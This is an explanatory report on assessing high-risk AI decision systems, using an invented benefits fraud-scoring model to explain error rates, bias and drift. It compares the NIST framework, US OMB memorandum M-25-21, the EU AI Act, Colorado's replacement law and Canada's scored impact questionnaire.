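# Assessing High-Risk AI Systems: Fitness for Purpose, Bias and Monitoring After Deployment

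## What an assessment of a high-risk AI system has to find out

A high-risk AI system is one whose use can seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, lenders use them to score borrowers, and public authorities use them to help decide who gets a benefit and which claims need further review. An organisation has to decide whether to use such a system and, later, whether to keep using it. Assessment instruments are structured tools for making these decisions: questionnaires, test protocols, audit procedures and monitoring plans.

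In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month and has too few staff to check each one for fraud. It uses a model, which is software trained on old case files to give every application a score. The model flags applications that score above a fixed cut-off, and case handlers check those. In one month, 500 applications are wrong, meaning that the applicant would get money the rules do not allow. The model flags 1,000 applications, of which 300 are wrong and 700 are correct. Of the 9,000 it does not flag, 200 are wrong and 8,800 are correct.

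| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four ratios come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of all applications that are wrong: 500 of 10,000, or 5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of wrong applications that the model flags: 300 of 500, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged applications that are wrong: 300 of 1,000, or 30%.
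- The false positive rate is the share of right applications that the model flags anyway: 700 of 9,500, or about 7.4%.

The 700 wrongly flagged people in the top row make up 7.4% of the people whose applications are in order, but 70% of the people under investigation. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the model look much better. They differ so much because right applications outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a small share of the right applications can be more people than a large share of the wrong ones. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, precision equals s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)), which here is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.07), or 30%. Accuracy, the share of applications that the model sorts correctly, is no help here, because it is 91% for this model and would be 95% for a model that flagged nobody.

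A real office would not have every figure in the table, either. Its staff check the flagged applications, so they find out that 300 are wrong and 700 are right, which gives them the system's precision. They cannot tell the 200 wrong applications that were not flagged from the 8,800 right ones without checking them. To estimate sensitivity, the office must therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged applications. Only about one in 45 of these is wrong, so the checks take a lot of work and recover little money.

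Computer Weekly reported that Denmark's benefits authority uses up to 60 algorithms to select people for investigation. Danish law lets the authorities merge data on millions of residents for this purpose, including their residency status and citizenship. Amnesty International wants a ban on using data about "foreign affiliation", or proxies for it, in such scoring.

### What the table leaves open

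A system is fit for purpose if it does the job an organisation uses it for well enough to justify its use, in that particular place and on those particular people. A sensitivity of 60% is not enough to judge this without a comparison. If case handlers picked 1,000 applications at random, they would find about 50 of the 500 wrong ones, while the model finds 300 for the same work. The model is therefore better than random selection, but it may be no better than an experienced case handler who reads the forms.

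The answer also depends on how a check affects the 700. If a clerk glances at a payslip, the check barely affects them. If the office freezes payments until the check is over, 700 households a month may be waiting for their rent money. The office is also looking for fraud, while the table counts all wrong applications, whether the applicant lied or misread the question about a partner's income.

Even if the office is satisfied on all of that, it still does not know who the 700 people falsely flagged are. The four cells of the table would be the same whether false flags fell evenly across the city or mostly on immigrants, and the office could only find out by splitting the table by group. So a model can be worth using on average and still treat some people unfairly. The lottery, by contrast, treats every group alike, apart from chance differences, but misses 450 of the 500 wrong applications.

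Some harm would not appear even in a table split by group. Suppose the flags cluster on two housing estates. Each check may be defensible on its own, but residents see their neighbours investigated month after month and conclude that applying brings trouble. Some who are entitled to the benefit stop applying, and they appear in none of the four cells because they never sent a form. This is community-level harm, which is damage to a group or place as a whole. No single decision shows it, so an assessor who looks only at decisions will miss it.

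A model's precision can also change after launch, even if the model itself does not. Suppose the office simplifies its form and the number of wrong applications drops from 500 to 200 a month. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate as before, the model now flags 120 wrong applications and about 722 right ones, so its precision falls from 30% to about 14%. About six out of seven people under investigation now submitted correct applications. A test before launch could not have caught this, because the form changed afterwards. But monitoring can't replace that test, because a model that has never found much fraud can keep missing it while its monthly results stay steady.

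An assessment has to find out whether the system does its job, whether it unfairly harms some groups or communities, and whether it keeps working once it is in use.

### Who assesses, and for what decision

The invented model is clearly high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes among its high-risk examples a system that looks for signs of fraud in benefit applications and passes the flagged ones to a human case handler. Such a system is high-risk even if the case handler makes the final decision, because its flags determine which applicants face scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, and so affect access to the benefit. Software that only routes applications to the right department is not in this category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that errors or biases in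 high-risk systems of this kind may wrongly mark people as ineligible, single them out for inspection or move them down the queue.

The US federal term is "high-impact", from the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its definition, given in full in AGORA's archive copy, *Memo 25-21* (2025), requires the output to be a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A flag on a claim seems to meet this definition because it is the whole basis for the decision to investigate, though an agency might argue that it is only one input to the final ruling. Canada uses a questionnaire to assign each system an impact level from I to IV.

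The provider and the deployer of an AI system share the work. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of the AI Act's text, defines a provider, in short, as the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The software firm behind the invented model is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer, unless the office built the model itself, in which case it is both. The same article defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider specifies. A firm could therefore truthfully report good performance on national pension claims even if its model were the wrong tool for housing benefit in one city.

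Bias can also come from either party. The firm may have trained the model on skewed case files, or the office may feed it records of past investigations that concentrated on the two estates. EU legislators recognised this in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. They concluded that deployers, too, should have a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under safeguards. Without data on ethnicity or disability, the office cannot break down its table by those characteristics.

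An impact assessment examines and documents what a system is for, whom it affects and what harm it could do. It is made before the system is used and updated later. In an audit, someone other than the team that built the system examines it or its records against stated criteria. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) notes, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, that people often confuse the two. An audit is narrower, covering how the system functions and whether the description of it is accurate. An auditor could confirm every number in the benefits office's table without considering whether the office should freeze payments.

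If the invented office were a US federal agency, its own staff would fill in the impact assessment before the model went live. The requirements, in the text that AGORA reproduces, include:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process;
- the quality of the data and their fitness for that purpose;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
- a schedule for reassessment, and the costs.

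A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development then writes down concerns and gaps. Those comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and the whole document informs that official's decision to sign. Afterwards the agency must keep monitoring the system and safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, by contrast, is voluntary guidance.

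Everyone in this chain works for the same agency. Watkins and colleagues, who compared impact assessments in five older fields, describe accountability as a relationship between an actor, who gives an account of a system, and a forum, which judges the account and can demand changes. They consider it crucial that the assessor be independent of both. The federal arrangement only partly meets that standard, because the reviewer is independent of the developers but not of the agency that wants the tool.

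They also raise the difficulty that an "impact" is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the harm itself. I think the benefits table illustrates this rather well.

The office can count 700 false flags, but it has no count of missed rent payments or sleepless nights. Watkins and colleagues warn that the impacts an institution documents can differ greatly from what people experience.

### From environmental statements to algorithms

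Impact assessment was in use long before it was applied to AI. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, federal agencies must examine how a major project would affect the human environment and report the result in an environmental impact statement. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recounts that agencies had to reply formally to every comment on a statement, even one outside their remit, and that this opened up decisions they had been used to making internally.

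*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) draws a broader lesson from that history: a law's rules about who answers to whom matter more than its rules about what the report must contain. Community advocates sued regulators, developers appealed rulings, and new public interest organisations formed to bring cases. The law gave advocates a place to make demands, even though they did not win every ruling. Watkins and colleagues, however, cite research on how environmental assessment helped development projects get approved, and on how the World Bank used it to "greenwash" exploitative ones.

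Assessments of privacy, data protection and human rights were modelled on environmental impact assessments. In Britain, public bodies wrote equality impact assessments to document that they had considered how a new policy would affect protected groups. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, places algorithmic impact assessment somewhere between equality and data protection assessments, and describes it as "an immature field awaiting concrete proposals".

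Within weeks, in April 2018, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a full procedure for public agencies, building on older frameworks and on Andrew Selbst's "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing. In an earlier post, the AI Now Institute (2018) had urged New York City's upcoming task force on automated decision systems to consider the idea.

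Under this process, the benefits office would publish its definition of an automated decision system and disclose the model's purpose and reach before buying it. The office would assess the model for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and plan how to give outside researchers access once the model is running. Members of the public would then comment, and anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could take the matter to an oversight body or a court. The office would repeat the process on a regular schedule, for example every two years.

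This procedure differs from a data protection assessment in its outside elements. Reisman and colleagues observe that an organisation need not share a data protection assessment with the public and that no external researcher reviews it. Outside scrutiny can reveal harms that the office is badly placed to see. Residents of the two estates know that their neighbours have stopped applying, while the office sees only a slight drop in applications. Reisman and colleagues also wanted the procedure to cover systems that never pass through normal purchasing, such as the analytics platform that the company Palantir supplied free of charge to the New Orleans police.

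They warned that without oversight, agencies could complete the assessment as a formality and then ignore it. Three years later, Watkins and colleagues still found a lack of empirical evidence on whether algorithmic impact assessment would be an effective, or even desirable, way to govern these systems.

### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. The texts of rules and questionnaires show what an organisation must ask and whom it must tell. Measurement theory can show whether something the office records, such as an incorrect application, is a sound proxy for what it wants to measure, such as fraud. Controlled experiments, in which researchers vary only one thing, can isolate causes. For example, if researchers give case handlers the same file with and without a flag, any difference in their rulings is caused by the flag.

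Audits of systems in use can establish how often a model errs on real records and whose records it gets wrong. Testimony from affected people can reveal harms that nobody thought to count, including applications that never arrived. Monitoring data can show that a figure has changed and roughly when, but finding out why usually takes further work. Compliance records and surveys show how many organisations carry out the assessments the rules require. Case reports can show whether officials repaired the system, switched it off or left it running when the findings were bad.

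## The NIST framework and the legal duties in the United States and the European Union

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2020, Congress directed it to write a resource for organisations that build or use AI, and NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in 2023. The framework covers every sector and every kind of use. It is voluntary, so a benefits office doesn't have to follow it unless a contract or some other rule makes it binding.

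The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system does its intended job consistently ("valid and reliable", in NIST's words), does not endanger people, and withstands attacks and faults. Its makers and users are open about it and accountable for its results, and people can find out how it reached an output and what that output means. It protects privacy, and its makers and users manage harmful bias. An organisation can rarely achieve all seven fully. For example, a model that provides a reason for every flag may find fewer wrong applications than one that provides none, so somebody has to choose between them.

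The NIST framework divides the work into four functions. Under Govern, the organisation decides who is responsible for what at every stage. Under Map, it describes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could harm. Under Measure, it tests for the risks it has mapped, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each stating a result to reach.

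### From a stated purpose to a decision

The invented benefits office, whose model flags 1,000 of 10,000 applications a month, would document the model's intended purpose under Map 1.1 of the framework. It might write that the model should find applications that would pay out more than the rules allow, so that a case handler can check them before the first payment. If the stated purpose were to find fraud, the office could not use its count of wrong applications to judge whether the model works, because that count includes honest mistakes. Under Map 1.5, the office would also record how much risk it will tolerate.

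Measure 2.5 calls for a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable and a record of its limits, for example that the vendor tested it only on pension claims. Under Measure 2.11, the office evaluates fairness and bias, so it splits its table by group. Under Manage 1.1, somebody must then determine whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". NIST's *Manage*, a page of the Playbook that accompanies the framework, recommends weighing the system's negative risks against its benefits at this point. It notes that AI may be the wrong solution to the problem and advises organisations to consider alternatives that do not use it. For this office, those would be random checks or an experienced case handler reading the forms.

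An assessor can't tick off "valid and reliable" as it stands. The phrase has to become a question, with evidence that can answer it and a threshold that separates a good answer from a bad one. The office might fill these in as follows:

| Subcategory | Question | Evidence | Threshold (the office's choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1 | What decision does a flag lead to, and about whom? | Signed statement of purpose | The statement names the decision and the people |
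| Measure 2.5 | What share of flagged applications are wrong, and what share of wrong ones does the model flag? | Checked files, plus a random sample of unflagged ones | Precision of at least 25%, sensitivity of at least 50% |
| Measure 2.11 | Does the false positive rate differ between groups? | The same files, split by group | No group's rate exceeds 1.25 times the overall rate |
| Manage 1.1 | Should the office go ahead? | The results above, next to those of random checks | The model meets every threshold, or a named official records why the office proceeds anyway |

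The model's precision of 30% and sensitivity of 60% are enough for Measure 2.5 because they meet the office's own requirements, which NIST lets it set. If the office had required 40% precision, the same model would have failed, and the office would still have followed the framework. In the Playbook, NIST says an organisation's risk tolerance is based on industry practice, the organisation's own values and legal requirements. Where no outside rule exists, the organisation can develop its own plan.

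Let V be the value of catching one wrong application and H the harm of investigating one household whose application is in order, both measured in the same unit. Ignoring staff costs, checks at precision p do more good than harm if p × V is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means that p must exceed H / (V + H). If the harm is a third of the value, the threshold is 25%, which the model meets. If the two are equal, perhaps because a check freezes a family's rent money, the threshold is 50%, which the model does not meet. People who disagree about the threshold are therefore largely disagreeing about H, which the office has never measured.

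NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST's website still carried version 1.0, with a notice that a revised version was in progress, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework. Some passages clearly fall under the White House's instruction, such as the Playbook's advice to seek outside perspectives where a team lacks demographic diversity. The fate of Measure 2.11 is harder to predict, because an office can compare error rates between groups without mentioning any of the listed subjects.

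### The rules for US federal agencies

Federal agencies do not have the option of ignoring risk management. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025, binds nearly all of them, though intelligence agencies need not follow its risk practices and national security systems fall outside it. The memorandum's definition of high-impact AI turns, as the previous section explained, on whether the output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. The effect has to fall on at least one of the following:

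- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information.

A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, one of which is detecting fraudulent use of government services. An agency official who disagrees about a particular system has to notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The presumption is limited because it covers only AI that meets the principal-basis test.

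For every high-impact use, the agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor withholds the code, model and data, the agency can query the service and observe its outputs, or send the vendor test data and obtain the results.
2. Complete the impact assessment that the previous section described, and update it over the system's life. It has to cover the effects of not using AI as well.
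3. Monitor the system for adverse effects and for changes in the system, its data or the context of use, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train the people who operate the system, on that particular system, and assess them.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An existing appeals process will do.
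7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the system.

The practices set no numerical thresholds. An agency must plan to discontinue a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what that level is. Qualifiers in the practices also allow an agency to comply while doing little if it finds monitoring infeasible or an appeal inappropriate.

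Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. However, a Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a specific system after determining in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power. They must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency also publishes a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

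Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The memorandum does not define "limited". The agency should still apply the practices to pilots where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in and out. Letting people opt in and out suits a chatbot better than a fraud model, because few people would volunteer to be investigated and those who had lied on the form would be the most likely to opt out.

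The Office of Management and Budget states in a footnote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so nobody outside the government can enforce it directly. A wrongly flagged applicant would have to rely on other laws.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum. M-24-10 had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI uses, which M-25-21 merges into one. M-25-21 keeps some form of the earlier provisions on impact assessments, real-world testing, independent review within the agency, monitoring, training, human oversight, waivers and appeals.

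Several protections in M-24-10 were not kept. For rights-impacting AI, agencies had to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and mitigate those that led to unlawful discrimination. They also had to notify people when AI had helped make an adverse decision about them, and offer an opt-out where practicable. M-24-10 also directed agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, which was close to a threshold, though a vague one.

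Under the 2025 rules, an agency still has to describe data on legally protected classes when applicable, plan for expected harms such as unlawful discrimination, and watch for violations of civil rights law. But no practice explicitly requires the agency to split its error table by group, so it could plausibly comply without doing so.

### What the EU asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act puts most of the work on the provider, the firm that supplies the system, whereas M-25-21 addresses only the agency that uses it. The main duties for high-risk systems are:

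| Article | Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Run a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use | Provider |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias | Provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Provider; the deployer assigns competent staff |
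| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy in the instructions | Provider |
| 43 | Establish before sale that the system meets the requirements, and do so again after a substantial modification | Provider, in some cases with an outside body |
| 72 | Collect and analyse performance data after sale, following a written plan | Provider, partly with data from deployers |

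Article 9 goes further than NIST on thresholds by requiring providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The firm behind the benefits model therefore may not choose a pass mark after seeing its results. But the firm still chooses the mark, and Article 15 also sets no number for the "appropriate" accuracy it requires.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits, hiring and credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment in Article 43 itself and then signs a declaration that the system conforms. This self-assessment is not an audit as defined in this report. Biometric systems are the main exception to self-assessment. Their providers need an outside body, known as a notified body, unless they have fully applied the relevant standards. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical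 device, generally goes through that product's existing approval procedure.

The benefits office also has duties as a deployer, mostly under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, ensure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. As a public body, it must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

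These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The benefits model is a stand-alone system, so the earlier date applies, although the original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in service comply.

Harmonised standards are a major reason for the delay. These are technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other means, but then they must show that those means meet the requirements. A firm that wants to know what "sufficiently representative"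 means in practice would look first to the standards.

The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025, prEN 18286, on quality management, became the first draft to reach public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. Drafts on risk management, data sets, bias and other subjects were further behind. When the Commission proposed the delay in November, no standard for the high-risk duties had reached the Official Journal. Firms can already certify their AI management under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, but a certificate does not create the presumption.

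Even finished standards may not settle the threshold problem, because they have to cover systems for exam grading, border control and credit scoring, and no single false positive rate would suit them all.

### Colorado replaces assessment with disclosure

Colorado's legislature passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, complete impact assessments and run a risk management programme, with the NIST framework as one standard for judging the programme. Legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then sued the state, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement law. The law firm Davis Polk noted that it omits the duty of reasonable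 care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments.

As of December 2026, Colorado's AI law requires nothing of deployers in practice. The 2024 act's replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The repeal clause, on the bill's last page, also takes effect only on that date, so read literally, the bill leaves the old act on the books for the second half of 2026. Lawyers have not treated the old act as in force. Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded in May that it would not take effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still described it in late November as never implemented. xAI's pending challenge could also delay the new start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

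From January, a developer must give deployers a statement of intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. A deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in a consequential decision about them, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the technology materially influences a decision and the outcome is bad for the person, the deployer must explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask to correct inaccurate personal data, though not a score or prediction, and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

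The law's requirements for that review are among its more demanding. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

The law does not require a deployer to test for accuracy or bias. Errors are discovered mainly when someone complains, but a single rejected applicant cannot tell whether a system rejects people from one neighbourhood more often than people from another. The invented fraud model might be exempt even from these duties. The law covers public benefits but excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", and a flag that delays someone's benefit could arguably count as either fraud prevention or an eligibility decision.

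Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies. For the first fiscal year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it needs 0.4 of a full-time post.

Colorado's attorney general must also adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights before the law takes effect. The office filed draft rules on 11 August and took comments until at least 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

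### Who should choose the measures and thresholds

None of these instruments sets a general pass mark for accuracy or bias. NIST, the Office of Management and Budget and the EU leave the organisation under assessment to set its own, and Colorado does not require one.

There is a reasonable case for letting the office set its own thresholds instead of fixing them in law. A false positive rate of 7% may be tolerable if a clerk only glances at a payslip but indefensible if the office freezes rent money, and a legislator cannot foresee every such difference. The office also knows its caseload better than a regulator does. Fixed thresholds would encourage gaming, too. If the law demanded 50% precision, the benefits office could comply by flagging only the 100 most blatant applications and finding 60 of them wrong, although its sensitivity would drop from 60% to 12%.

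Businesses also object to the cost of detailed rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that parts of Colorado's revised draft go beyond the statute, are infeasible and differ unnecessarily from similar federal and state frameworks. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. That complaint is fair, but it concerns timing and paperwork more than who should decide how many false flags are acceptable.

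The case against letting offices choose their own measures starts with the threshold formula, H / (V + H). The office gains V, the money it saves, while the households it wrongly investigates bear the harm, H. An office that sets its own threshold therefore has a reason to assume that H is small, and it can do so in good faith because it has no record of that harm. Self-chosen measures also make systems hard to compare. If one city requires 25% precision and another 40%, both can report that their models passed, and an auditor who checks each model against its own city's criteria will agree.

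Outside pressure could correct for this, but the people affected have few ways to apply it. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, criticises the Colorado law for exempting many industries that are likely to use such technology and for not letting individuals sue over violations. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked the attorney general in October to strengthen the rules.

Regulators could let an organisation set its own thresholds but require it to do so before testing, as Article 9 already does, and to publish them with its estimate of H. Someone independent of the system's owner could review that estimate, ideally after hearing from people who have been investigated. The argument from local differences is weaker where hundreds of offices do much the same job, as with housing benefit. In such cases, a regulator could reasonably set minimums for both precision and sensitivity, so that no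 office could meet one by giving up the other.

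## Questionnaires that score or describe a system's impact

Canada's federal government gives its departments less freedom than NIST and the US Office of Management and Budget allow. Like them, it doesn't specify how accurate a system must be, but it sets how many points each answer in an impact assessment is worth and which duties follow from the total. In the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, the deployer describes the risks in words instead of scoring them.

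Canada uses the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete it and publish the results before it starts using a system that makes or supports an administrative decision, including a system that only advises an official. If the invented benefits office were a Canadian federal department, its fraud model would need an assessment.

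### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

The current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to control the risks. Points for the risk answers add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169. Mitigation points are totalled separately, up to 77.

If the mitigation score is at least 61.6, which is 80% of its maximum, the tool reduces the raw score by 15% to get the current score. Otherwise, the current score equals the raw score. The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76%.

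Suppose the fraud model scores as follows. The maximums are Canada's, and the model's points are invented.

| Area | Maximum | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 34 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **96** |
| Consultations | 10 | 4 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 67 | 57 |
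| **Mitigation score** | **77** | **61** |

A mitigation score of 61 is 79% of the maximum, just below the threshold for the deduction. The current score is therefore 96, or 57%, which puts the model in Level III, "high impact".

The office now sets up a process for detecting changes in the model's performance, which it didn't have before. This changes one answer and, in this example, earns two points. The mitigation score rises to 63, or 82%, so the tool deducts 14.4 points. The current score falls to 81.6, or 48%, which moves the model down to Level II, "moderate impact", although it still wrongly flags 700 households a month.

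A mitigation answer can move a system to a lower level in this way if its raw score is between 44 and 49, 87 and 99, or 129 and 149. The deduction never lowers a system by more than one level. A risk answer can also move a system across a cut-off. For example, 84 points is 49.7% of the maximum, and three more points raise that to 51.5%.

### What each level requires

The duties below come from the directive as it stood before it was amended in June 2025. The deputy head is a department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

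| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | A system may make it | A system may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and a course | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
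| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain decisions also grows, from a general explanation on a website to an individual explanation for each person refused a benefit.

Because it answered one question differently, the benefits office no longer needs the deputy head's approval, published documentation about the model, or a human to make the final decision. Monitoring is an improvement, but it is a poor reason to let a model decide alone.

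The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the June 2025 amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring. A government consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), had proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff override the system, and use those records to correct problems.

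### How far the answers can be trusted

The department answers the questions itself. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives their wording, and many of them are good. A department must state its current performance, the change it expects from the system and whether it considered non-automated alternatives. It must also say whether any variable could be a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race, and whether it has assessed the system's performance for clients of different ages, genders and ethnicities.

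But if the office finds a difference between groups, the next question is whether the difference is "justified", yes or no. The questionnaire sets no limit on how large the difference can be. An office whose model falsely flags immigrants twice as often as other applicants could answer yes and give its reasons.

The questions about effects on rights, health and money concern individuals. A department must also name any groups of clients that will suffer most and say whether it consulted communities that the system will harm. Its answers could reveal the problem on the two housing estates, but a department answering a question about clients could easily overlook residents who have stopped applying.

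Departments complete the assessment twice, at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch. In the design phase, many mitigation questions begin "Will you", so a department can answer yes based on a plan. Before launch, the same questions begin "Have you" or "Is there", and the department publishes this second version as its final result.

The Secretariat's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know the answer is harder to defend. This is sensible for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on the risk questions it gives a department a lower risk score for not knowing the risks. Suppose the benefits office has never looked into what frozen payments do to households, and therefore chooses the lowest-scoring option on four impact questions, losing three points on each. Its raw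 score drops from 96 to 84, which puts the model in Level II even without the mitigation deduction.

Peer review should catch some of this. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first checks the answers against the available information and confirms the impact level. A reviewer who finds discrepancies should not continue until the department has dealt with them. The department selects the reviewer and may pay them, although the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that the department must manage. The bigger gap is that Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that underestimates a system's risks enough to place it in Level I also avoids the expert who would have corrected the mistake.

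### From 57 questions to 106

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version of the questionnaire, had around 57 questions. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply by April 2020. Later editions from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 48 risk and 33 mitigation questions, then 51 and 34. The 2023 revision added questions on the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. The 2025 revision asked for more detail about systems and their impacts and gave departments more space for explanations.

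Consultation also carries more weight now, with up to 10 of 77 mitigation points, compared with 2 of 46 in the edition with 51 risk questions. But the 80% rule and the cut-offs stayed the same, and a department can still get the full deduction without consulting anyone, because it needs 62 points and the other mitigation area offers 67.

### The EU's assessment has no score

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from three kinds of deployer, which the compliance website Agent Liability EU lists as public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk in life and health insurance. The benefits office, as a public body, must set down six things before it first uses the model:

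- the process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- its arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with an explanatory notice. The Commission also invited deployers to try it on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator, of the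 results.

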